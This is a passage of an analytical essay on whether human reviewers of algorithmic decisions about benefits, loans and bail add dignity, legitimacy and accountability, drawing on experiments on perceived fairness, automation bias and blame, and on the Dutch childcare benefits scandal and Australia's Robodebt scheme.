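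For most decisions about benefits or loans, then, an agency that cares about dignity should start by explaining the decision honestly, giving the person a chance to respond, and making sure the response can really change the result. A human decision-maker adds most where the decision condemns someone, as a criminal conviction does. The arguments from role-reversibility and mercy are strongest in these cases, and the question is usually what one particular person did.

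### What people say about machine decisions

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about 15 fictional decisions. In each, a computer system had refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, frozen their bank account, or moved them off an overbooked flight. Most came with one of four kinds of explanation.

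Many participants first reacted to the indignity or strangeness of having a computer decide. One said a decision was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignored the man's actual ability. Another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation", and a third called the system "rude". These complaints reflect two of the four demands, that applicants be judged as individuals and that they be heard.

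But not everyone objected. One participant thought it was right to refuse a loan when the explanation told the applicant how much more income he would have needed. Another said you can't really judge a computer, because it just does what you tell it.

The researchers then ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people each saw a single kind of explanation, or none, for a series of cases, and the kind of explanation made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the other, 65 people saw the same applicant refused by four lenders or insurers, each with a different explanation. They rated the process lower when the explanation compared the applicant with a similar past customer than when it described what would have changed the result.

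A machine made every decision, so this difference came from the explanation. That fits the view that how people are treated matters. But the same statistical model could produce both the explanation people liked better and the one they disliked, so a company could make its customers feel more like individuals without changing how it judges them.

The study can't show that people would have felt more respected by a human, because none of the decisions had a human decision-maker. People might have made the same complaint about percentages if a bank clerk had read the refusal off a statistical table. Every decision also went against the applicant, so it is hard to separate indignity from disappointment. Binns and colleagues dropped the survey questions on interactional justice, which cover dignity and respect, partly because they were too specific to humans to make sense for a computer. The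 online results are therefore about fairness, and the evidence on dignity comes from the 19 interviews.

*The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* also asked people to judge fictional AI decisions and explain their answers in their own words. It sorted the explanations into 23 categories under four themes: the human aspect of decision-making, the data, the social impact of AI and the properties of the tools. People do mention the human element when asked about fairness, but as one concern among several.

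A better test would vary who decides separately from how people are treated, and include good news as well as bad. As an invented example, suppose people rated how respected they felt out of 100, and gave 70 to a human who listened and explained, 40 to a human who did neither, 62 to a machine that did both and 32 to a machine that did neither. Listening and explaining would then add 30 points whether a human or a machine decided, while having a human decide would add only 8. Real ratings would help an agency choose between hiring more reviewers and writing better explanations.

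Even a perfect survey would measure only whether people *feel* respected. That matters in itself, and it is direct evidence about convention, since a machine's decision can be insulting partly because people take it as an insult. But people can feel respected without being respected. The woman whose benefit an official cancelled in ten seconds might rate the agency highly because she saw a signature on the letter.

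## Legitimacy: whether human involvement makes decisions more acceptable

If she did, the signature would have made the decision more acceptable to her without making it better. It would have strengthened her belief in the agency's right to decide (its perceived legitimacy) but not the right itself (its normative legitimacy). A town may likewise trust a charming magistrate who takes bribes and resent an honest one who keeps ruling against popular local families.

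Political scientists trace legitimacy to who authorises a decision (input), how officials reach it (throughput) and what it achieves (output). A benefits agency has input legitimacy if elected legislators gave it the power to decide claims, throughput legitimacy if it hears claimants and treats them evenly, and output legitimacy if the money reaches people who qualify. Whether the agency meets these standards is a separate question from whether people think it does.

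Caseworkers are not elected, so their approval adds no authority from voters unless the law gave the decision to an official. A legislature could authorise an algorithm instead. Human reviewers have improved the quality of decisions in some courts and agencies and worsened it in others. The best argument for adding a person to make decisions more legitimate is therefore about the process by which they are made.

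### Why being heard matters to people who lose

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) review the psychology of procedural justice. People who think a tribunal treated them fairly are more likely to recognise its authority and accept its decision. They tend to see a procedure as fair if they could present their side, the decision-maker seemed neutral, and they got honest and adequate reasons, which it is mostly the losing side that asks for.

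Speaking gives people a chance to affect the result, but they may value it even when their views have little influence on the decision-maker, because it shows that they count as members of the community. However, they have to feel that somebody heard them, and if they think that speaking cannot change anything, having spoken can make the process seem *less* fair.

The theory doesn't settle whether people will prefer human or machine judges. They should prefer humans if only a person can really listen, but machines may seem more neutral. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated in 1977 that law might seem more impartial if computers replaced judges, whom the public suspects of prejudice and privilege.

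### A hearing before a machine

In September 2020, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked 1,710 Americans to read about John Smith, who wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John always loses, but the decision is made by either a human or an algorithm, with or without a hearing. It either follows a flowchart, so that John could work out how much each factor mattered, or is too complex to describe simply. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail case.

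| Effect on the fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| John could follow how the decision was made | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, the hearing and the flowchart together raised fairness ratings about as much as having a human judge did, so an algorithm that offers both should seem roughly as fair as a human who offers neither. But a hearing raised the ratings of human judges at least as much as those of algorithms. When John had a hearing, human judges were still rated about 0.65 higher. A court could use this result to justify replacing a judge who decides without a hearing with an algorithm that offers one, but not to justify replacing a judge who already holds hearings.

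The experiments also tested why people preferred humans. In a statistical analysis of the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy explained 29 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27 per cent. Whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective explained 12 per cent, and whether John felt able to voice his arguments explained only 2 per cent. People therefore seem to prefer humans more for their perceived accuracy and thoroughness than for their ability to listen, so the gap could shrink as people see evidence that algorithms are accurate.

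That analysis is weaker than the main results. It assumes that, after accounting for people's trust in legal authorities and the type of decision-maker, nothing else affects both their beliefs about accuracy and their fairness ratings. Participants also rated fairness first, so those who had just called the algorithm unfair may have marked down its accuracy to match, even though the researchers had described both decision-makers as highly accurate.

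The preference for humans may depend on the task. In the first experiment, the gap was 0.35 for the camera and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but this difference could easily be due to chance. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an earlier American experiment by Lee, in which people rated humans and algorithms about equally fair at scheduling and assigning work, but thought algorithms were less fair than humans at hiring and evaluating staff.

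### When a person has the last word

Most courts and agencies that use algorithms keep a person in charge, at least formally. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants read about either a thorough review or a brief one, according to NJB's seminar notice on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Human review entirely closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the scrutiny was minimal.

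The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. An agency that measured only average acceptance could miss this difference, and the people it failed to reassure might have the best reasons to be suspicious.

A smaller experiment had similar results. Demir, Rose and colleagues (*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, 2026) gave 264 people different information about who had made a legal decision. Participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, and hybrid decisions as about as fair as human ones. But if the three groups were the same size, the experiment could have missed a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between hybrid and human judges.

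Who authorised a decision matters more in politics, because political decisions affect whole populations. In Starke and Lünich's 2020 experiment, 572 members of a German online panel each read about one of three ways to set the European Union's budget: politicians decided alone, politicians chose among an algorithm's suggestions, or the algorithm decided alone. The table compares the last two with politicians alone, on a five-point scale.

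| Perceived legitimacy, compared with politicians alone | Politicians with algorithm | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Input: people like me had a say | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Throughput: the process was fair | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Output: it will achieve its goals | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Output: I accept the decision | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.35 |

Participants rated politicians working with an algorithm about as highly as politicians alone on everything except input. Even politicians alone scored only 1.9 out of 5 on input, so participants were comparing the algorithm with a process in which they already felt they had little say.

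*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) found almost the same pattern in a 2022 survey that asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, a council of citizens proposed the sites. In the other, an AI proposed them, partly from data on how well local people would accept turbines. Officials had the final say in both. On a five-point scale, the AI version scored only 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy, and there was no detectable difference in fairness or output legitimacy.

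Other experiments support keeping a person involved. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair governance with humans and machines* (2023), people rated algorithmic predictions with a high level of human involvement as fairest and full automation as least fair. The title of Naomi Aoki's experiment on public trust in AI, listed in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, emphasizes the importance of assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop".

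### When people prefer the algorithm

People do not always rate human decisions as more legitimate than algorithmic ones. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin asked Americans to rate the legitimacy of government decisions about potholes, police patrols, school funding, parole and health services on a scale from −100 to 100. One group of 305 people rated human decisions and another of 294 rated algorithmic ones. The description of each decision gave an error rate between 10 and 50 per cent.

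| Who decides | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Human | −8.7 |
| Algorithm, with a professional hired to oversee it | +8.9 |
| Algorithm, and the government tells citizens about it | −3.9 |
| Algorithm, with neither oversight nor notice | −26.4 |

People rated decisions by an algorithm with an overseer as much more legitimate than those by a human, and decisions by an algorithm with a simple notice as slightly more legitimate. Each additional 10 percentage points of mistakes lowered the perceived legitimacy of a human decision by about 15 points, compared with about 11 for an algorithmic one. People also objected more when humans relied on general data from the internet than when algorithms did.

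The last row probably overstates how much people dislike unsupervised algorithms. Its description stated that the organisation neither notified citizens nor provided oversight, which sounds like wrongdoing. The descriptions of human decisions included no such statement.

Lünich and colleagues list other experiments, some of which found that people rated AI decisions as fairer than human ones, some the reverse, and some no difference. *Fair governance with humans and machines* found lower ratings for human decisions in predictive policing. People may welcome an algorithm where they distrust the officials it would replace, but this explanation needs a direct test. Most of this research comes from Western democracies, so it provides little evidence about countries where people trust officials much more or much less.

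Having someone oversee the algorithm doesn't always make decisions seem more legitimate either. Martin and Waldman used almost the same description of an overseer in a companion study of companies' decisions about adverts, music, videos, hiring and insurance. Compared with a simple notice, an overseer made decisions seem slightly less legitimate or made no clear difference. A right to appeal to a review board was the only safeguard that reliably helped people accept a bad result. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports another study, which found that people saw decisions as fairer when they could contest them, but found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect.

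An appeal lets the affected person challenge a decision themselves. People may reasonably think this protects them more than an overseer hired by the company does, especially if they don't trust the company.

### Reassurance without protection

These experiments are relevant to a serious objection to human oversight. If people accept decisions more readily when they believe a person was involved, but cannot tell whether that person did anything useful, an organisation can gain acceptance by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. Chen and colleagues (2026) call this danger "human-washing".

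The experiments support the first part of the argument well. Starke and Lünich showed every participant the same budget, and people were more willing to accept it when politicians were involved. Waldman and Martin's results are stronger evidence because they stated the error rate separately. Compared with a notice, hiring an overseer raised legitimacy by 11 points, about as much as cutting the algorithm's errors by 10 percentage points. A government could therefore gain about as much approval by hiring an overseer who corrects nothing as by reducing wrong decisions from 30 to 20 per cent.

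Participants may have assumed the overseer would correct future mistakes, which would be a sensible reason to approve. But the government would get their approval whether or not the overseer corrected them.

The evidence that people cannot distinguish good oversight from bad is less conclusive, because each participant in the 2026 court experiments read about only one kind of review. Someone who reads that a judge briefly reviewed a recommendation may not know how long a proper review takes, but might object if they saw a ten-second review beside a half-hour one. In real life, however, people affected by a decision rarely get that comparison, and they usually cannot tell from a letter with an official's name on it how long the official spent.

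People react to unfairness when they are told about it. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants rated a discriminatory algorithm worse than every alternative on fairness, trust, objectivity and support, in both hiring and bail. Martin and Waldman found that a company's use of race made even a favourable decision seem less legitimate than an unfavourable one that didn't use race, and a right of appeal restored little of the lost legitimacy. So human involvement will not make every decision acceptable to people. It is most likely to mislead them when a system's faults are hidden, as they were at first in Michigan's fraud system.

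Involving a human can make decisions more acceptable but worse. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites research in which putting a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decision-making but decreased its accuracy.

An agency that wanted to earn public acceptance could publish how long reviewers spend on a case, how often they change the result and how many of those changes turn out to be right. People would then have some basis for trusting careful oversight more than sign-off without real review.

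### The value of acceptance

Some would reply that acceptance is valuable even if it doesn't improve the decision. A defendant who thinks a bail hearing was fair may be more likely to come back to court, and so avoid being jailed for missing the date. Chen and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others that links perceived fairness with obeying the law. They also quote the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who argues that litigants' satisfaction matters even though it doesn't prove a procedure is fair.

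A fair court has good reason to care about how it appears. If its algorithm is accurate and even-handed but defendants distrust it, a judge who explains the result may win the court the trust it deserves. The case for a human reviewer is much weaker when the reviewer makes an unfair process look fair, because people who comply then give up their money or freedom to an authority that has misled them.

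Trust can also make people more or less likely to appeal. Someone who distrusts the whole agency may see no point in appealing, but so may someone who thinks an official has already checked the case. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 people and every appeal would succeed. If 40 of them appeal when told that a computer decided, but only 25 appeal when the letter carries an official's signature, the signature leaves 15 more people without money they are owed. An agency should therefore not treat a fall in appeals as evidence that its decisions have improved.

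The experiments are weak evidence of which effect is larger, because participants rated decisions about strangers, imaginary applicants or public policy. Rating a stranger's bail hearing as 4 instead of 5 is very different from deciding whether to turn up at court. Research on people's experience of human courts, such as a study of Polish criminal defendants that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite, suggests that fair treatment affects how legitimate courts seem. But this doesn't show that an algorithm with a nominal reviewer would have the same effect.

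### Applying a rule that nobody understands

An official may have no right to make a decision even if everyone accepts it. Philosophers who defend this view start from what it means to apply the law to someone. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that courts are distinctive because people take part by offering evidence and reasoned arguments, and that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys the court's integrity. Jeremy Waldron similarly argues that law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

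An official who applies a rule must therefore be able to respond when someone argues that it doesn't fit their case. The official has to know why the rule produces this result and be prepared to defend or change it. Suppose a caseworker tells a father that he has lost a benefit because his score was 17. He asks what he should have done differently, and neither the caseworker nor anyone else at the agency knows. He can object, but the agency can't give him any reasoning to dispute. On this view, the caseworker can stop the payments but lacks the authority to do so.

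This is an objection to unexplained rules, whether a person or an algorithm applies them. Adding a person who doesn't understand the score would not resolve it, although it might satisfy most participants in the court experiments.

Critics reply that human reasoning is often just as obscure. A judge may sincerely give one reason for a sentence but have been influenced by another. Very few judges would have any authority if officials lost it whenever they could not fully explain a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues, quoted by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, argue that algorithms offer "far greater" visibility into the ingredients and motivations of decisions, which makes discrimination easier to find.

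The critics are right that we cannot require judges to know exactly why they decided as they did. But even an incomplete reason gives the defendant something to dispute and another court something to test. "Your score was 17" does not, though an algorithm that follows a clear flowchart does. The objection that algorithms don't give reasons therefore applies only to some of them, and an agency can often avoid it by choosing a simpler algorithm.

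Legitimacy also depends on what the official uses the score for. Judges can rely on DNA tests that few of them could carry out and still keep their authority, because the test is evidence about a fact and the judge can explain why that fact matters. A risk score can serve as similar evidence if somebody has checked its accuracy and the official weighs it with other evidence. The Colorado teams used their score this way. They had heard the report and could defend a decision to investigate without mentioning the number. If the score alone settles the case, it becomes the rule for deciding it, and the official needs to be able to justify that rule.

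## Accountability: who answers for a shared decision

Accountability is the arrangement that makes an agency give people the justification it owes them. Without it, the agency may never give one. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

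The definition is deliberately narrow. An agency that publishes its algorithm's error rates is being transparent, but it isn't accountable until a particular body examines them. Consulting families before buying a tool doesn't count either, because accountability comes after the fact. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences, though they can be informal. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot impose a penalty but can still get people redress.

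Accountability also differs from causal responsibility, blame and legal liability. Suppose a contractor's software counts a man's wages twice, and a caseworker signs the letter that stops his benefit. The programmer, the caseworker and the manager who bought the software all helped cause the mistake. Blame is the judgement that one of them behaved badly, and it may be unfair to the caseworker if the screen showed only a total. Legal liability is a duty to put things right, and the agency may owe the man his money even if nobody behaved badly. The agency can meet that duty by paying him, without explaining itself to anyone.

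### What answering would take

The forum has to find the right actor before it can hold the agency accountable. Bovens calls the difficulty of doing this the problem of many hands, and describes four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold accountable the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers the last approach morally much better than blaming people for their position.

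A signature identifies who signed a decision, which seems to make individual accountability easy, but the signer may have contributed very little to it. And if the software wrongly cuts off one group more often than another, the organisation has to answer for that pattern, because no single signed decision accounts for it.

The caseworker can explain why they accepted the figure, but probably not how the software produced it. A full explanation requires a record of what the caseworker saw and a contractor who is obliged to explain the rest. The forum must be able to question both of them, which is difficult if the contractor treats its method as a trade secret. To pass judgement, the forum also needs a standard. If the agency never told staff when to distrust the software, it is hard to say whether this caseworker fell short. Finally, the consequences have to fall on someone who can fix the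 problem, because reprimanding the caseworker won't stop the software from counting other people's wages twice.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. The argument is that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can know how it will behave and control it. But when a machine learns from data, nobody writes its rules, and its makers cannot predict everything it will do. If it causes harm, its makers lacked the knowledge and control that would make it fair to hold them responsible. The machine isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.

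*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes an AI triage tool that wrongly rates a patient as low priority, with fatal results, and notes that recent replies make such cases look less intractable. One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they didn't foresee the particular harm. If tests showed that the tool misrates one urgent patient in 200, the hospital knew that some patients would be misrated, even though it could not have known that this patient would be one of them. The hospital can be asked why it considered that risk acceptable and what it did to catch the errors.

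This doesn't cover failures that nobody could have foreseen, even with careful testing. Perhaps nobody is to blame for them, as with some side effects of new medicines. A legislature can still decide in advance who must pay, just as employers often pay for their employees' mistakes. That compensates the family, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks somebody must be held to blame for a wrongful death.

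Another reply is that usually too many people are responsible, rather than too few. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) cites Kiener's term for this, "responsibility abundance". It is close to the problem of many hands, which existed in bureaucracies long before they used algorithms.

The replies are convincing for most decisions about benefits, loans and bail, because an organisation can answer for a system without a human reviewer, even when no individual deserves blame for a particular output. Adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily close the gap either, since by Matthias's own reasoning a reviewer who can neither understand nor control the output isn't responsible for it.

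### Blaming the nearest person

A reviewer may be blamed for a failure over which they had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the system, because the nearest operator takes the blame.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much was left, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the filters and told workers to cut corners when testing valves. The *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear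 Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. The complaint is that they took nearly all the blame, when the people who designed the control room and ran the plant had as much to do with it. (Elish analyses a few famous accidents, which shows that this can happen but not how often.)

A later case is less clear-cut. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver deserved some blame for streaming a television show on a phone. But people are bad at watching a car that almost always drives itself, and Uber had given one person that job.

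Organisations can also deliberately point to their reviewers as the ones who made a decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, in which families of patients who had died allege that an algorithm wrongly denied care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If so, the reviewers should be able to explain individual refusals. If they approved whatever the algorithm proposed, the company is attributing decisions to people who did not make them.

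The law can encourage this. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the EU's proposed AI liability directive, since withdrawn, did not cover systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies a reason to say they had a human in the loop. This incentive is part of Green's complaint that oversight rules help agencies avoid responsibility.

### When a reviewer is fairly responsible

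Philosophers usually say that someone is morally responsible for a bad outcome only if they helped to cause it and understood enough about what they were doing. To meet these conditions, a reviewer needs much the same things as for effective oversight: knowledge, the power to change the result, enough time and no strong reason to ignore problems.

Suppose an official has seven and a half hours to review 120 recommendations, and reading a file properly takes 20 minutes. That leaves under four minutes per case, or enough time to read at most 22 files properly. If a mistake in one of the other 98 gets through, the manager who set the quota should answer for it. The same is true if the agency punishes staff for overriding the software but never for following it. Spatola (2026) likewise warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that agencies may confuse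 "human presence with human judgment".

A reviewer who has enough time but doesn't use it should be judged differently. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without looking at readily available contrary evidence from people who know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. It counts the failure to look as negligence, which is plausible. But whether evidence is readily available depends on the employer as well as the reviewer.

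How responsible reviewers feel depends on whether they have a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten emergencies and had seven seconds in each to choose what it should do. A simulated AI ruled out unsafe actions, leaving some people with six options and others with four, two or only one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

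People given only one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, but they didn't hold the developer any more responsible. People with two options felt as responsible as those with six. Only those with one option made better decisions than those with all six, so restricting options improved safety only when it left the overseer with no alternatives to choose between.

An agency could abuse this by giving reviewers a second option that would never make sense to choose. The reviewers may then go on feeling responsible for decisions they don't control. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and say they should not satisfy a legal requirement for oversight.

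### Do people check more carefully when they have to answer?

If they do, accountability also improves decisions. There is certainly room for improvement. For Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer that announced events and told them what to do. The computer failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without it missed only 0.2. On six other events the computer gave instructions that contradicted the gauges. The students knew that the gauges were always right and the computer wasn't, but they followed the computer 3.9 times out of six. (They still handled more events correctly overall than students without the computer, 89 against 84.)

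Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer of these errors when they thought they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to justify other things, such as their response speed, did not have the same effect. An agency that questions its staff only about their backlog probably won't get them to check the software more carefully.

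*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but not if they were accountable for their performance.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias* tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more often, but that may be because careful pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible for their passengers that an experimenter can't add much, and the same may be true of judges and social workers.

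What people have to answer for also matters. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that forecasters were more accurate when held accountable for getting the answer right than for how they reasoned. Child protection agencies, unlike forecasters, often don't find out whether they were right, so a forum would do better to question them about a random sample of decisions, including unnecessary visits, than to wait for a tragedy.

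### Whom the public blames

Judges may follow a recommendation partly because they expect it to protect them from blame, but it doesn't seem to reduce public blame much. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) told Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver who then killed a pedestrian. Some people read that the judge had decided alone, and others that the judge had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

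In the first study, with 2,765 people, those who read that the judge had followed the algorithm blamed the judge slightly more than those who read that the judge had decided alone. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce how much they blamed the judge. A second study found no significant difference. Some people seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm was shirking the job.

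Doctors may get more legal protection if they follow an AI's advice. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), American experiments suggest that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting such advice. If so, the risk of liability gives doctors a reason to follow the advice even when they have good grounds to reject it.

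People hold a human reviewer somewhat less responsible when the reviewer has little to do. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) told 300 adults about a legal decision that went wrong and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were.

| What the AI did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
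|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Recommended a decision that the reviewer could check and change | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors | 3.9 | 4.8 |

Even in the last case, the reviewer's score was not far below the middle of the scale. The three descriptions differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which differences mattered.

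When people don't know which member of a human-AI team was at fault, they tend to assume that the human was in charge. In four experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues described a bank employee whose team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, without saying who was at fault. People held the employee 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being the employee. They saw the AI as having less freedom to act. The experiments were not preregistered, but the result appeared in all four.

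These findings are compatible because people may partly excuse a reviewer if they know how little the reviewer could do, but the public usually doesn't know. In experiments described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people held the human user of an AI less responsible when the story included the AI's developer. A news report that mentions only the reviewer will probably lead people to hold the reviewer more responsible.

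Organisations don't reliably escape blame by using an algorithm. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by a public body. Respondents held the body no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, but they held it less responsible if an outside company had built the algorithm. Private companies may be blamed less for using algorithms, since *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm discriminated than when a person did.

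Some of the blame can even end up with the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm. Of these, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. They then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and had to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 per cent of these cases, depending on how one counts, some of the AI's share went to its user or the victim instead of the company that had deployed it. A victim who has lost $100,000 normally receives $1,000 less in compensation for each percentage point of fault, and under the strictest rule receives nothing if they are even one per cent at fault.

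Most of these experiments vary what the human or the AI did, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when an agency adds a reviewer to a system that had none.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International, staff who received a high-scoring application were not told why its score was high.

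The reviewers therefore could not see that nationality had helped to select a family. They also believed they had little discretion. The tax administration read the law as all or nothing, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Under that reading, a mother who had received €12,000 but could not prove she had paid €400 of her own share would have to repay all €12,000, even if a careful reviewer found no other problem.

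Some of the harm came from human decisions rather than the algorithm. In one notorious operation, a team of investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, and the tax administration stopped the benefits of hundreds of families who used it. One of the administration's own lawyers did show sound judgement in 2017, writing a memo that called this treatment wrong and recommended compensation. Senior officials did not act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020.

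That December, a parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, the courts and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, led his party to victory two months later and stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax administration. Bovens had noted in 2007 that Dutch criminal liability does not extend to organs of the state. The data protection regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million, but the money stayed within the state.

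### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong after the government took officials out of the process. Before 2015, when tax records didn't match the income a benefit recipient had reported, an official normally investigated and could ask employers for pay records. The new system took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and treated any difference from their reported income as a likely debt unless they could prove otherwise. It soon sent about as many notices in a week as staff had handled in a year.

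Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The system would apply that average to the 13 fortnights she was on benefits and record A$13,000 in unreported income. An official who looked at her payslips would see the mistake in minutes.

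Human checking would have prevented many of the false debts, but only if officials had been free to reject the averaging. Officials instructed to apply it would have produced the same debts more slowly. The method itself was unlawful, as government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, and reviewing individual cases could not have changed that.

Some people did get a proper review. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that income averaging could not prove a debt. The government accepted the ruling in that case and did not appeal, but it continued the scheme. The tribunal had asked questions and passed judgement, yet the government faced no consequences. It gave up the method only in November 2019, when it faced a challenge in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

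In July 2023, a Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It criticised ministers and senior officials by name, but the ministers' party had already lost power. In 2024, the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had left. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. Later that year, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million of taxpayers' money.

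## Weighing fairer outcomes against dignity, legitimacy and accountability

An official with the time and power to check payslips would have given Robodebt's victims fewer false debts, a hearing, and somebody who had to answer for the result. The choice is harder when human involvement serves one of these aims at the expense of another. A judge may give a defendant the respect of a human decision and still make more mistakes than an algorithm, as most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did. A reviewer who signs everything may reassure the public while adding bias or correcting nothing.

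### Four ways to decide 10,000 claims

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims for a benefit, half from group A and half from group B. In each group, 4,000 people are entitled to it. An algorithm deciding alone refuses everyone who isn't entitled, but also wrongly refuses 200 entitled people in each group. If staff review every claim, wrong refusals rise to 250 in each group, because the staff are in a hurry and introduce more wrong refusals than they correct.

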